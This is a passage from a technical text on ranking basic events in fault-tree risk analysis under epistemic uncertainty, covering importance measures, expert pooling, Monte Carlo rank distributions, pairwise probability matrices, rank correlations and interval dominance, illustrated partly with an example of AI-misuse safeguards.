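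FV at the means gives the same order as RRW at the means. But an analyst who has run a simulation might prefer to calculate FV in every draw and average the results. Borgonovo (2008) proposed something similar for sorting components into safety categories, comparing the average of each importance measure with a threshold. He showed that the average equals the point estimate plus terms that come from the uncertainty. For the narrow-and-wide pair, those terms reverse the order:

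| Calculation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| FV at the medians | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| FV at the means | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average of FV over all draws | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| RRW at the medians | 11 | 1.1 |
| RRW at the means | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average of RRW over all draws | about 630 | about 4 |

Averaging FV over the draws gives a different result from calculating FV at the mean probabilities, because the average gives every draw the same weight. A draw with a total risk of 0.01 counts as much as one with a total risk of 0.5. X has the larger share of the risk in most draws, but Y has the larger share when the total risk is high. If the analyst weights each draw's FV by its total risk, the weighted average is exactly the FV at the means. Averaging RRW is even worse, because X's average of 630 comes mostly from the draws with the least total risk, where Y is almost impossible and eliminating X would leave almost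 no risk.

An average FV gives an event's expected share of the risk, but it is the wrong number for deciding which event to eliminate.

### Identical components and common causes

The linearity result fails when two events in the same cut set share an unknown probability, because the product of their means then underestimates the expected probability that both occur. For two identical pumps whose failure probability has a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, multiplying the means gives 0.000007, but the expected contribution is 0.00005. A ranking based on means would put a single-event cut set with a known probability of 0.00002 above the pumps, although eliminating it would remove less than half as much expected risk.

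Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant components at once, create the same problem. In the beta-factor model, a fraction beta of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all the components. The system formula then uses the same failure rate twice, once for separate failures and once for the common cause. Borgonovo and Smith point out that this breaks separability even if beta and the failure rate are independent.

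Identical components also complicate the meaning of "given that the event has happened". If one pump fails, that is evidence that pumps of that model are unreliable. Howard made the same point about nuclear plants, where one failure can significantly raise the probability that another plant in the group will fail. For the two pumps, a failure of the first raises the expected failure probability of the second from 0.0027 to about 0.019. Borgonovo and Smith's definition of ERAW includes this update, though they note that analysts usually leave it out. If the two pumps are the whole system, each has an ERAW of about 375 with the update and 53 without it. An analyst responding to an unexpected pump failure needs the updated figure, but one planning to take a pump out of service for maintenance needs the figure without the update, because switching off a working pump gives no evidence about the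 other one.

A simulation avoids the underestimate if it draws each shared parameter only once per trial. In every trial, the analyst calculates total risk with and without the event. The analyst then averages each total over all trials and divides one average by the other.

### The case for the median

Engineers who design nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes have argued about this choice for years. They combine many models of earthquakes and ground shaking, weighting each by how much they trust it. This gives a range of estimates for how often shaking of a given strength will occur, but the design has to use a single estimate. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main exchange, which took place in 2005.

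Abrahamson and Bommer argued against using the mean. They observed that for very rare earthquakes the mean is higher than even high percentiles of the distribution, which forces engineers to design for very strong shaking. They accepted that this was not a sufficient reason to abandon the mean, but they also considered it unstable. In addition, they interpreted the weights as degrees of confidence in the models, not as probabilities. If the weights are not probabilities, a weighted average of the models is not an expected value.

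*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005), written in reply, concluded that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs a single number. The mean fits the way safety goals and cost-benefit analyses use probability. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, the paper also pointed out that the median depends on how analysts divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic, which is often a matter of judgement.

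For example, a safeguard might fail with probability 0.001 against two types of attacker and 0.1 against a third, all equally common. If each attack comes from a random type, the variation is aleatory and the failure probability is 0.034. If all attacks come from one type and nobody knows which, the variation is epistemic. The mean is still 0.034, but the median is 0.001. A ranking based on medians could therefore change because an analyst reclassified the same uncertainty as epistemic instead of aleatory.

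McGuire and colleagues also answered the complaint about extreme models. They argued that analysts should remove an implausible model or give it a low weight, rather than choose a statistic that hardly responds to it.

Countries still differ on which number to use. In a survey of nuclear regulators and experts that Mäntyniemi and colleagues reproduce, Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom used the mean. Finland used the median, but for rarer earthquakes than Belgium (one in 100,000 years, against one in 10,000). Germany used the median for its southern sites and the 84th percentile for its northern ones.

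For decisions about expected harm, the argument for the mean is stronger. The objection that the mean is unstable still matters for rankings, because Y's place depends on the tail of its distribution, where nobody has data. The median does not solve this problem. It gives the same ranking whether Y has an error factor of 3 or 100, so it hides this dependence on the tail.

### Pooling several experts

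The same choice comes up when several experts give different probabilities for one event. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the n estimates divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the mean of the resulting distribution. The geometric mean behaves more like a median, and for a lognormal distribution it is the median.

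Five experts assess two safeguards. All five give the first a failure probability of 0.01. For the second they say 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

| Pooling rule | First safeguard | Second safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| Geometric mean | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The second safeguard is twice as likely to fail as the first by the arithmetic mean, but only one-sixth as likely by the geometric mean. The rankings disagree because of one expert's estimate of 0.1. Without it, the arithmetic mean for the second safeguard would be 0.0028, and both means would rank the first safeguard as more likely to fail.

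Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, defended using the geometric mean to pool an NRC expert panel's estimates of how often reactor pipes would break and let cooling water escape. The frequencies were very small, and some experts differed from the majority by several orders of magnitude. Brothers thought that a pooled estimate should reflect the group, with some allowance for the minority, and that no one person should control it. He also doubted the simple average's assumption that every panellist was equally expert on every question.

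His example has five estimates close to one in a million and one outlier:

| Outlier | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 0.0000175 | 0.0000023 |
| 100 times lower | 0.00000088 | 0.00000048 |

The geometric mean stays closer to the group with the high outlier, and the arithmetic mean stays closer with the low one. Most outliers in the NRC study were high, so Brothers considered the geometric mean reasonable there, but he did not think any rule suited every case. He argued partly that a lower estimate would avoid needless costs if the outlier was wrong. It would, but if the outlier was right, the lower estimate would leave a serious risk untreated. Staying close to the majority is also a different aim from estimating expected risk.

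The LessWrong forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and for small probabilities averaging them gives almost the same result as the geometric mean. The post's main objection is that averaging log odds can give inconsistent results. For example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. One commenter proposed rescaling the results to add up to 100%, but the post's author replied that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

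The post also argues that the arithmetic mean is correct if one expert is right and nobody knows which, and that a single unreliable expert can move an average of log odds without limit. For example, if one expert says the failure is impossible, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think.

Commenters replied that averaging log odds, or taking the median, had predicted outcomes better than the arithmetic mean on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is real evidence for ordinary forecasting questions, but weaker evidence for failures with probabilities of one in a thousand or less, because it takes thousands of such questions to show which rule is better. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket seem well worth buying.

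Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is more accurate depends on why the experts disagree. They may have seen different data. Suppose one expert has seen 1 failure in 1,000 tests of a safeguard, another has seen 30 failures in a separate 1,000 tests, and both started by treating every failure probability as equally likely. Their estimates are 0.002 and 0.031, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.0165 and a geometric mean of 0.0079. Someone who had seen all 2,000 tests would estimate 0.016, so the arithmetic mean is very close in this case.

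But one expert may know more than the other. Suppose the first has seen 100 tests without a failure, and the second has seen those tests and 9,900 more, also without a failure. Their estimates are about 0.01 and 0.0001. The second estimate is the correct one because it includes everything the first expert knows. The arithmetic mean is 0.005 and the geometric mean is 0.001, so the geometric mean is closer, though still ten times too high. A commenter on the LessWrong post found the same pattern in a simulation where experts watched one process for different lengths of time. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched longer, and averaging log odds gave those forecasts more influence.

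The result also depends on whether the analyst pools single estimates or distributions. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* covers experts who share their whole distribution for an unknown probability. If two people start from the same distribution and see different coin tosses, pooling their distributions geometrically has the same effect as averaging their data. If one saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 in another 100, the pooled distribution is that of someone who saw 50 in 100. For a common family of starting distributions and samples of equal size, the pooled probability of heads on the next toss is the arithmetic mean of their two predictions. In the example with 1 and 30 failures, pooling the distributions geometrically therefore gives 0.0165, twice the geometric mean of the two estimates. An analyst who reports using "geometric pooling" has to say whether they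 pooled estimates or distributions.

In a fault tree, the analyst must also choose whether to pool the experts' inputs or their results. The NRC study calculated a final estimate for each expert and then combined those estimates, which Brothers approved of because it kept each expert's answers consistent with one another. With arithmetic means, the order changes the result. If one expert gives both R and C a probability of 0.1 and another gives both 0.001, pooling the inputs first makes each 0.0505 and their product 0.0026. Calculating each expert's product first gives 0.01 and 0.000001, with a mean of 0.005. Pooling the inputs first means assuming that an expert who is pessimistic about refusal training could just as well be optimistic about the classifier, but each expert here gives both the same probability. With geometric means, both methods give 0.0001 for this cut set, but they can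 differ once the analyst adds several cut sets together.

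## How can a ranking be reported together with its uncertainty?

Ranking events using a single value for each probability produces one list, which does not show which neighbours are nearly tied. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, quoted by Borgonovo (2008), the US nuclear regulator asks plant operators to address how sensitive their component categories are to uncertain parameters. Analysts usually rank the events thousands of times, with a different plausible set of probabilities each time, and report how the ranks vary. They can report this variation in several ways, each of which leaves out something that another would show.

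### The Monte Carlo procedure

The idea of reporting a ranking with its uncertainty is about as old as computer programs for ranking basic events. Lambert (1975) presented one such program, IMPORTANCE, in his doctoral thesis, *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*. He suggested, among other future work, putting distributions on the failure rates and using Monte Carlo simulation "to determine the spread in the importance rankings". He already thought that poor failure data made fault trees more useful for relative comparisons than for absolute probabilities, and his program accepted relative failure rates in place of absolute ones.

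According to Borgonovo, Modarres and Agarwal presented the first systematic method in a 1996 conference paper. Modarres's textbook *Risk Analysis in Engineering* (2006) includes a section on uncertainty in the rank order. Borgonovo added the matrix of pairwise probabilities in 2008.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its distribution. Events that share a parameter get the same draw.
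2. Calculate total risk and the importance of every basic event from this one set of values.
3. Rank the events and note any ties.
4. Store the importance values and the ranks.
5. Repeat several thousand times. Borgonovo used 4,096 draws, and Borgonovo and Smith used 10,000.

In the four-safeguard example, one draw might give R = 0.004, C = 0.003, W = 0.0001 and M = 0.02. The Birnbaum order is then W, C, R, M, whereas at the medians it is C, W, R, M. The theft route accounts for 14% of the risk in this draw, compared with 5% at the medians.

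All the importance values in a ranking have to come from the same draw. Suppose only the probability for refusal training (R) is uncertain, with an error factor of 10. Theft defences (W) then have a higher RAW than R in every draw. If the analyst used one set of draws for W and another for R, R would appear to rank higher about 30% of the time.

### Percentile bars

The simplest report gives each event's importance as a range, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The NRC's SAPHIRE software draws these ranges as vertical bars, one per event. Borgonovo and Smith show such a chart for the RAW values in a NASA lunar mission model. They conclude that the bars overlap too much to separate important events from unimportant ones with certainty.

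But two bars can overlap even when the order is certain. When only R is uncertain, the bar for W runs from 26 to 1,667 and the bar for R from 10 to 667. The bars overlap from 26 to 667, yet W ranks higher in every draw. The bars show how far each value moves but not whether the values move together.

Comparing events at a single percentile can also mislead. In 2008 a group at the Polytechnic of Milan gave an example with two components whose importance values are uniformly distributed, from 0.0141 to 0.0155 for component A and from 0.002 to 0.0178 for component B. A has the higher value with probability 0.81, but ranking by the 95th percentile would put B first (0.017 against 0.015).

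### Rank distributions

An analyst can instead count how often each event takes each rank. The table shows the results for Birnbaum importance in the four-safeguard example, where the inputs are independent and each has an error factor of 10.

| Basic event | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (classifier misses the request) | 56% | 30% | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| W (theft defences fail) | 31% | 40% | 25% | 4% | 72% |
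| R (refusal training fails) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| M (theft goes unnoticed) | under 1% | 3% | 13% | 84% | 3% |

The last column is often the most useful, because a manager with money to protect two safeguards does not need to know which of the two ranks first. In general, an analyst can report the probability that an event is in the top k, where k is the number of items the budget covers.

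These probabilities each describe a single event, so they can make the whole list look more reliable than it is. C is in the top two in 86% of draws and W in 72%, but they are the top two together in only 58%. The complete order C, W, R, M occurs in 30% of draws. The analyst has to calculate the 58% and 30% from the stored draws, because the table does not contain enough information.

Borgonovo applies the same kind of count to safety categories. In each draw, he checks whether an event's FV and RAW exceed fixed thresholds, and he reports how often the event falls into each category. At the medians, W's FV is 0.048, just below his threshold of 0.05. But it exceeds the threshold in 49% of draws, so the "below threshold" classification holds in only about half of them.

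### The matrix of pairwise probabilities

Borgonovo's matrix has one row and one column for each event. Each entry is the share of draws in which the row's event is more important than the column's. For the same Birnbaum ranking, the matrix is:

| | C | W | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | – | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| **W** | 0.36 | – | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| **R** | 0.21 | 0.32 | – | 0.88 |
| **M** | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | – |

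The matrix shows only thin evidence that C ranks above W, but M almost certainly ranks below both. An event's average rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities in its column of the matrix. The average ranks are 1.6 for C, 2.0 for W, 2.6 for R and 3.8 for M.

The matrix does not show by how much one event exceeds another. For the narrow-and-wide pair, it would rank X higher, although eliminating Y removes more expected risk. An analyst should therefore print the mean importance or the expected risk removed next to the matrix. The matrix also grows quickly. The NASA model, with 872 basic events, has 379,756 pairs, so a printed report has to be limited to the pairs that affect a decision.

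#### Exact ties

Opposite entries of the matrix add up to 1 only if the probability of a tie is zero. Borgonovo states that they always add up to 1, but fault trees often produce exact ties. For example, R and C always have the same FV, so their two entries are both 0 if the analyst counts only draws in which one is strictly higher, and both 1 if the analyst also counts ties.

Counting each tie as half a win restores the sum of 1, but it makes the entries 0.5, the same as for two unrelated events that are equally likely to rank higher. More data could settle the order of the unrelated events but could never separate R from C. Borgonovo's matrix for a reactor model has values near 0.5 for groups of events that he says are tied in every draw. Strict counting would have given 0, so he must have counted ties as half, or something like rounding error must have decided them.

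For each pair of events, it is safer to report how often the first ranks higher, how often the two tie, and how often the second ranks higher. For R and C on FV, these frequencies are 0, 1 and 0. The program also needs a small tolerance when it compares values, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit and cause a tie to be recorded as a win.

### Turning the matrix back into a list

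Most users still want a list. The Milan group's method sorts events by pairwise probability and treats a middle band as a tie. If A is more important than B with a probability above 0.7, A goes first. If the probability is below 0.3, B goes first. Anything in between means that the two are equally important, and the decision can depend on cost or some other consideration. The group also mentions a narrower band, from 0.4 to 0.6. (In a later paper, Baraldi, Compare and Zio (2013), from the same group, used possibility theory in place of probability distributions.)

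The method uses Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, to avoid comparing every pair of events. It picks one event as the pivot, puts the more important events before it and the less important ones after it, and repeats this within each part. This saves less computation than it might seem, because every pair can be compared using the same stored draws, without running the risk model again.

#### A tie between unequal components

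In the group's smallest test case, components A and B back each other up, while a third component has no backup. At the mean reliabilities, the Birnbaum importance is 0.0149 for A and 0.0099 for B. With uncertainty included, the probability that A is more important than B is 0.49997, so the method treats them as tied.

This result follows from the group's inputs. A is more important than B whenever B has the higher failure rate, because A then protects the system from a less reliable partner. B's failure rate has a higher mean than A's but also a wider distribution, with an error factor of about 9 compared with about 5 for A. The two medians differ by less than 0.1%, so either component is about equally likely to have the higher rate. This is another case in which comparing means leads to a different conclusion from comparing medians.

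A's importance is still one and a half times B's on average, so reducing A's failure probability would lower expected risk one and a half times as much as the same reduction in B's. A manager would want to know this, and calling the two tied leaves it out.

#### Direct comparison and rank distributions

The group's larger test case has six components. The system needs two of the three components A, B and C, a fourth component that has no backup, and one of the remaining two. C here is not the classifier from the four-safeguard example. At the mean reliabilities, B ranks above C, with Birnbaum values of 0.048 and 0.040. In the simulation, C is more important than B with probability 0.512, so the two tie. The final ranking puts the component without a backup first, followed by A, then B and C together, then the remaining two.

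The group compared this with a method from Modarres's textbook, which uses the rank distributions. For each rank that C can take, the method multiplies the probability of that rank by the probability that B has the same rank or a worse one, and adds up the results. C scores 0.665 against B, and B scores 0.649 against C.

The two scores add up to 1.314 because the calculation counts a shared rank as a win for both components. Dividing the excess over 1 equally would give C a score of 0.508, almost the same as direct comparison gives, so double counting explains nearly all of the difference. Double counting can also affect the final list, because with a tie band of 0.4 to 0.6, either component can come first, depending on which one the sort uses as the pivot.

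Even without double counting, rank distributions do not record which ranks occurred in the same draw. Suppose the order of three events is J, K, L in half the draws and L, J, K in the other half. J is always ahead of K, but the rank distributions show only that J is first or second and K is second or third, each half the time. Someone who treated the two distributions as independent would conclude that J beats K 75% of the time and ties with it 25% of the time. The result also depends on L, which has nothing to do with whether J is more important than K.

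The Milan group also objected that ranks omit the size of the differences between values. Pairwise probabilities omit it too, because they record only which value was higher.

#### Ties that do not carry over

A tie band can remove one advantage the group listed for direct comparison, which is independence from the choice of pivot. In the four-safeguard matrix, C ties with W (0.64) and W ties with R (0.68), but C ranks above R (0.79). Starting the sort from C, as the group's rule requires, gives C and W tied, then R, then M. Starting from W gives C, W and R tied, then M. An analyst who uses a tie band should therefore also publish the matrix, so that readers can see which ties depend on the starting point.

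### Cycles

Pairwise probabilities can also contradict each other outright. Suppose that each of three events, D, E and F, can cause the top event alone, and that three experts estimate each probability. The estimates, in thousandths, are:

- D: 2, 4 and 9
- E: 1, 6 and 8
- F: 3, 5 and 7.

The analyst gives each estimate a weight of one third and draws the three probabilities independently. D is higher than E in five of the nine possible combinations, E is higher than F in five, and F is higher than D in five, so no list can agree with all three comparisons. Without a tie band, the order depends on which event the sort starts from. Starting from D gives F, D, E; starting from E gives D, E, F; and starting from F gives E, F, D.

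Mathematicians call this the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox. It cannot happen when an analyst directly compares independent lognormal variables. One lognormal is higher than another in more than half of the draws only if its median is higher, and medians always form a consistent order. Demler and Demler (2023) prove this for normal and lognormal distributions, and for any set of symmetric distributions, in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, a paper on clinical trial statistics.

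The Birnbaum ranking of the four safeguards is safe because each importance value is a single lognormal probability. A ranking is not guaranteed to be safe if events appear in several cut sets, since a sum of lognormals is not lognormal, or if the analyst pools experts who disagree, as with D, E and F.

Demler and Demler also give limits on how strong a cycle can be. If independent variables form a cycle, the lowest probability in it is at most 0.618 for three variables and at most 0.75 for any number. Importance values often depend on the same inputs, so they may not be independent, but a similar limit still applies to three events. In any draw, at most two of "D above E", "E above F" and "F above D" can be true, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and the lowest is at most two thirds. A tie band that extends to 0.7 therefore rules out a three-event cycle of clear wins. It does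 not rule out longer ones, since four dependent events can form a cycle in which every probability is 0.75.

Cycles may be uncommon. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) calculates that three pairwise probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 have only about a 1% chance of forming a cycle that independent variables could produce. Probabilities in a real fault tree are not picked this way, so this figure does not estimate how often risk models contain cycles. Demler and Demler found a cycle among four treatment groups in a trial with 25,371 patients, although each group's advantage over the next was very small.

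An analyst who looks only for winning probabilities above 0.5 can miss a cycle when ties are possible. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (2026) includes a cycle with winning probabilities of 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64. Each variable in the cycle beats the next more often than it loses to it, but wins less than half the time because some comparisons are ties.

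Ranking by a single number for each event avoids cycles. D, E and F all have a mean of 5 thousandths and an average rank of 2, so they tie whichever number is used. Ranking by average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position. *Aggregation of importance measures for decision making in reliability engineering* uses Borda scores to merge the rankings from several importance measures into one.

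*Components importance ranking considering the effect of epistemic uncertainty* (2020) proposes a different single number, which measures how much a change in a component's state shifts the whole distribution of system reliability. Ranking by this number also gives a consistent list, but the list alone doesn't show how likely any two components are to be in the right order. A practical report can sort the events by expected risk removed and use the pairwise probabilities only to show how certain each position is.

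### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation measures with one number how well two complete rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of items that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

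As Conover (2002), in *Some Locally Most Powerful Rank Tests For Correlation*, points out, both coefficients give agreement at the bottom of the list as much weight as agreement at the top. That is a poor match for most safety decisions, where nobody acts on the bottom half. In 1987 Iman and Conover proposed replacing the ranks with Savage scores, which are much larger for the top positions. With n events, the score for rank i is

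S(i) = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n

For four events, the Savage scores are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the gap between first and second place is three times the gap between third and fourth. The top-down correlation is the correlation between two sets of Savage scores.

The table compares the order C, W, R, M with three others, each of which swaps one pair of neighbours.

| Other ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Top-down |
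|---|---|---|---|
| W, C, R, M (top pair swapped) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| C, R, W, M (middle pair swapped) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| C, W, M, R (bottom pair swapped) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

An analyst can also correlate the point-estimate ranking with the ranking in each draw and report the average. For the Birnbaum ranking of the four safeguards, with error factors of 10, the average is 0.72 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.62 for the top-down correlation. The top-down figure is lower because the uncertainty is mostly about the top places, while M nearly always comes last.

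Exact ties need care here as well. The software company WaveMetrics gives this formula for the top-down correlation, where the sum runs over all events and each term multiplies an event's two scores:

(sum of the products − n) / (n − S(1))

Its documentation tells users to enter ties as repeated ranks, such as 1, 2, 2, 4. Applying the formula literally to two identical rankings with that tie gives 1.43, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula requires the scores to add up to n, and repeated ranks change that total. Giving tied events the average of the scores for the places they occupy restores the total, and the analyst can then calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

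Borgonovo and Smith used both kinds of correlation to compare RAW with their version that includes epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was 0.97 for the ranks and 0.99 for the Savage scores, so they concluded that the disagreement was mostly among unimportant events. But 530 of the 872 events were tied for first or last place under both measures. Uncertainty could not change the places of these events, so including them made both correlations higher than they would be for only the events whose order was in doubt.

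### Sampling error

A simulation adds its own error because it uses a limited number of draws. If the true pairwise probability is p and the analyst uses N independent draws, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For C and W on Birnbaum importance, where p is 0.64, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 with 100 draws, 0.009 with 10,000 and 0.0009 with a million. Borgonovo's 4,096 draws came from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads the values more evenly than random draws do and usually gives the same accuracy with fewer draws.

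It takes about 6,700 independent random draws to distinguish the Milan group's 0.512 from an even chance, and about a billion to distinguish 0.49997. If one event never ranks above another in 4,096 independent draws, the true probability that it does could still be as high as about 0.0007, so an entry of 0 or 1 doesn't prove that the order is fixed.

Sampling error also affects the importance values. In Borgonovo and Smith's test with independent inputs, where the extended and ordinary RAW should be equal, the simulation gave 10.52 for one event instead of 10.60. This difference is less than 1%, but it can swap the ranks of two nearly tied events.

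More draws reduce this kind of error but not the epistemic uncertainty. With a billion draws, the probability that C ranks above W would still be 0.64, though estimated more precisely. It would change only if the developer learned more about R and M.

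## What can be ranked when no probability distribution can be defended?

Pairwise probabilities and rank distributions require a probability distribution for every input. Test records can support one for a common pump, but for an untested safeguard, an expert may be able to say only that the failure probability lies between 0.001 and 0.1. An analyst who fits a lognormal to those two numbers adds a median, a mean and a shape that the expert never supplied.

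These additions can decide the ranking. Suppose the expert gives that range for M (theft goes unnoticed), and tests have established that R (refusal training fails) has a probability of 0.03. The Birnbaum importance of C (classifier misses the request) is then 0.03, and that of W (theft defences fail) is the unknown probability of M. At least three distributions fit what the expert said:

| Distribution for M | Mean of M | Probability that W ranks above C |
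|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with 90% of its weight in the range | 0.027 | 0.22 |
| Uniform over the logarithm of the range | 0.021 | 0.26 |
| Uniform over the range | 0.051 | 0.71 |

C ranks first under two of them and W under the third, whether the analyst ranks by the mean or the pairwise probability. *On imprecision in relation to uncertainty importance measures* similarly criticizes measures of how much each input adds to the uncertainty of the total. These measures usually rest on subjective probabilities, so they do not reflect how imprecise those probabilities are.

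Bayesians reply that a decision needs a distribution anyway. A manager who pays to improve one safeguard instead of another is acting as if the first had the higher expected benefit. Someone who refuses to write down a distribution still has to choose, but on grounds that nobody else can inspect. This is a good argument for a manager who must decide today, but the manager's need for a distribution doesn't show that the expert had one to give. The argument also doesn't matter if every distribution within the expert's bounds gives the same ranking.

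### Interval dominance

Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, give only a lower and an upper bound for each basic event's probability. Event A dominates event B if A is at least as important for every combination of probabilities within the bounds, and strictly more important for at least one. A then ranks at least as high as B under any distribution within the bounds, including one with shared uncertainty. If B is more important than A at any point within the bounds, a distribution concentrated at that point would rank B higher.

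The bounds can come from data. In Toppila and Salo's example, a component fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.031 for its failure probability. *Tools for analyzing epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic risk analysis* (Laitonen, Losoi and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the test with two events that can each cause the top event alone. If A's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.1 and B's between 0.005 and 0.05, neither dominates on Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), because the ranges overlap. If better data narrow the ranges to 0.03–0.07 and 0.005–0.025, A dominates B.

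In the four-safeguard example, the 5th and 95th percentiles can serve as bounds. With an error factor of 3, C, W and R all dominate M on Birnbaum importance, but none of the three dominates another, so the developer learns that M ranks last but not which safeguard ranks first. With an error factor of 10, no safeguard dominates another.

Dominance is much harder to achieve than a high pairwise probability. If a comparison involves m separate inputs with the same error factor, dominance requires the medians of the two products to differ by a factor of at least (error factor)^m, because every input could be at its least favourable bound. A pairwise probability of 95% requires a factor of only (error factor)^√m.

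| Inputs compared | Error factor | Gap needed for 95% pairwise probability | Gap needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | about 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the inputs were independent lognormals, a pair that barely passed the dominance test would have a pairwise probability of 99% with two inputs and 99.95% with four. At an error factor of 3, the FV order of the two routes to harm has a pairwise probability of 99%, but it fails the test because the medians differ by a factor of only 20.

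Dominance still does not make a ranking certain, because the true values may lie outside the bounds. If 31 independent inputs each have a 90% interval, all 31 intervals contain their true values only about 4% of the time. And if experts give ranges that are too narrow, some dominances will be false.

The dominances form a partial order, so some pairs of events are ranked and others are not. Toppila and Salo draw it as a graph with an arrow for each dominance. Unlike pairwise probabilities, the arrows can never form a cycle, because if, everywhere within the bounds, A is at least as important as B and B is at least as important as C, then A is at least as important as C. The graph also limits each event's rank, so an event that four others dominate can be fifth at best.

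When events are ranked by FV, the graph has no arrow between R and C because they always tie. It also has no arrow between R and W, but better data could settle their order. An analyst should draw events that always tie as a single point to distinguish them from pairs like R and W.

### The heat-removal case

Toppila and Salo explain the calculation with a system of seven components. The top event occurs when component 1 or 2 fails, component 3 or 4 fails, and either component 7 or both 5 and 6 fail. This gives eight minimal cut sets: {1, 3, 7}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 3, 7}, {2, 4, 7} and the same four with 5 and 6 in place of 7. When every component's failure probability is 0.02, component 7 has an FV of 0.98, components 1 to 4 each have 0.5, and components 5 and 6 each have about 0.02.

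Suppose each probability can lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. To check whether 1 dominates 5 on FV:

1. Only the numerators matter for the order, and cut sets that contain both 1 and 5 cancel.
2. The remaining cut sets with 1 add up to p1 × p7 × (p3 + p4), and those with 5 add up to p2 × p5 × p6 × (p3 + p4).
3. The factor (p3 + p4) cancels, so 1 ranks at least as high as 5 whenever p1 × p7 is at least p2 × p5 × p6.
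4. The lowest possible value of p1 × p7 is 0.0001, and the highest possible value of p2 × p5 × p6 is 0.000027. So 1 dominates 5.

The full FV order has three levels, with component 7 at the top, 1 to 4 in the middle, and 5 and 6 at the bottom. Under Toppila and Salo's criterion, component 1 dominates 5 until the upper bound passes 0.046, and 7 dominates 5 until the bound reaches 0.1. The criterion therefore does not support their statement that no component dominates another if the upper bound rises to 0.04.

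On Birnbaum importance, 7 does not dominate 1 even with the narrower bounds, although 7's value is about twice as high when every probability is 0.02. The comparison is between p1 + p2, which can be as low as 0.02, and p7 + p5 × p6, which can be as high as 0.031. FV usually involves more uncertain inputs than Birnbaum, but here more of the ranking holds under FV.

Larger trees need a computer. The difference between two numerators is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so its lowest value can be found by setting every probability to one of its bounds. With 31 events, there are about two billion such combinations for each pair, but most don't need checking. A probability that can only raise the difference can stay at its lower bound, and one that can only lower it can stay at its upper bound. The program has to try both bounds only for probabilities that could raise or lower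 the difference, depending on the values of the others.

Toppila and Salo applied the method to a nuclear reactor's residual heat removal system, which cools the fuel after shutdown. The model, from Finland's state research centre VTT, had 31 basic events and 147 minimal cut sets of one to three events. The bounds were 90% confidence intervals. Among the 465 pairs of events, they found "relatively few dominances" on FV and concluded that uncertainty had a large effect on the priorities. The events ranked 5th and 12th at the point estimates had FVs of 0.059 and 0.0052, yet neither dominated the other.

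An elevenfold gap is substantial, so the 5th-ranked item may still be much more likely than not to belong above the 12th. The missing arrow means only that some combination of probabilities within the intervals reverses their order. The case is therefore good evidence that bounds alone cannot support a complete ranking, but weaker evidence that the conventional ranking was wrong.

Toppila and Salo (2013), in *A Computational Framework for Prioritization of Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, report that a tailored algorithm solved the case in seconds, and they expect it to handle much larger models in reasonable time. Laitonen and colleagues, four students working for VTT, reproduced the dominances with their own program, but it took 4.27 hours, compared with under 15 seconds for the original. Their program called one recursive function more than five million times, and the work in that function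 grows exponentially with the number of events in the worst case.

Laitonen and colleagues also noted that the method does not handle shared uncertainty, so one pump can be at its lower bound while an identical pump is at its upper bound. This limitation can hide a real dominance but cannot create a false one. In the seven-component system, if components 1 and 2 are identical, p1 and p2 cancel, and component 1 dominates component 5 up to an upper bound of 0.1 instead of 0.046.

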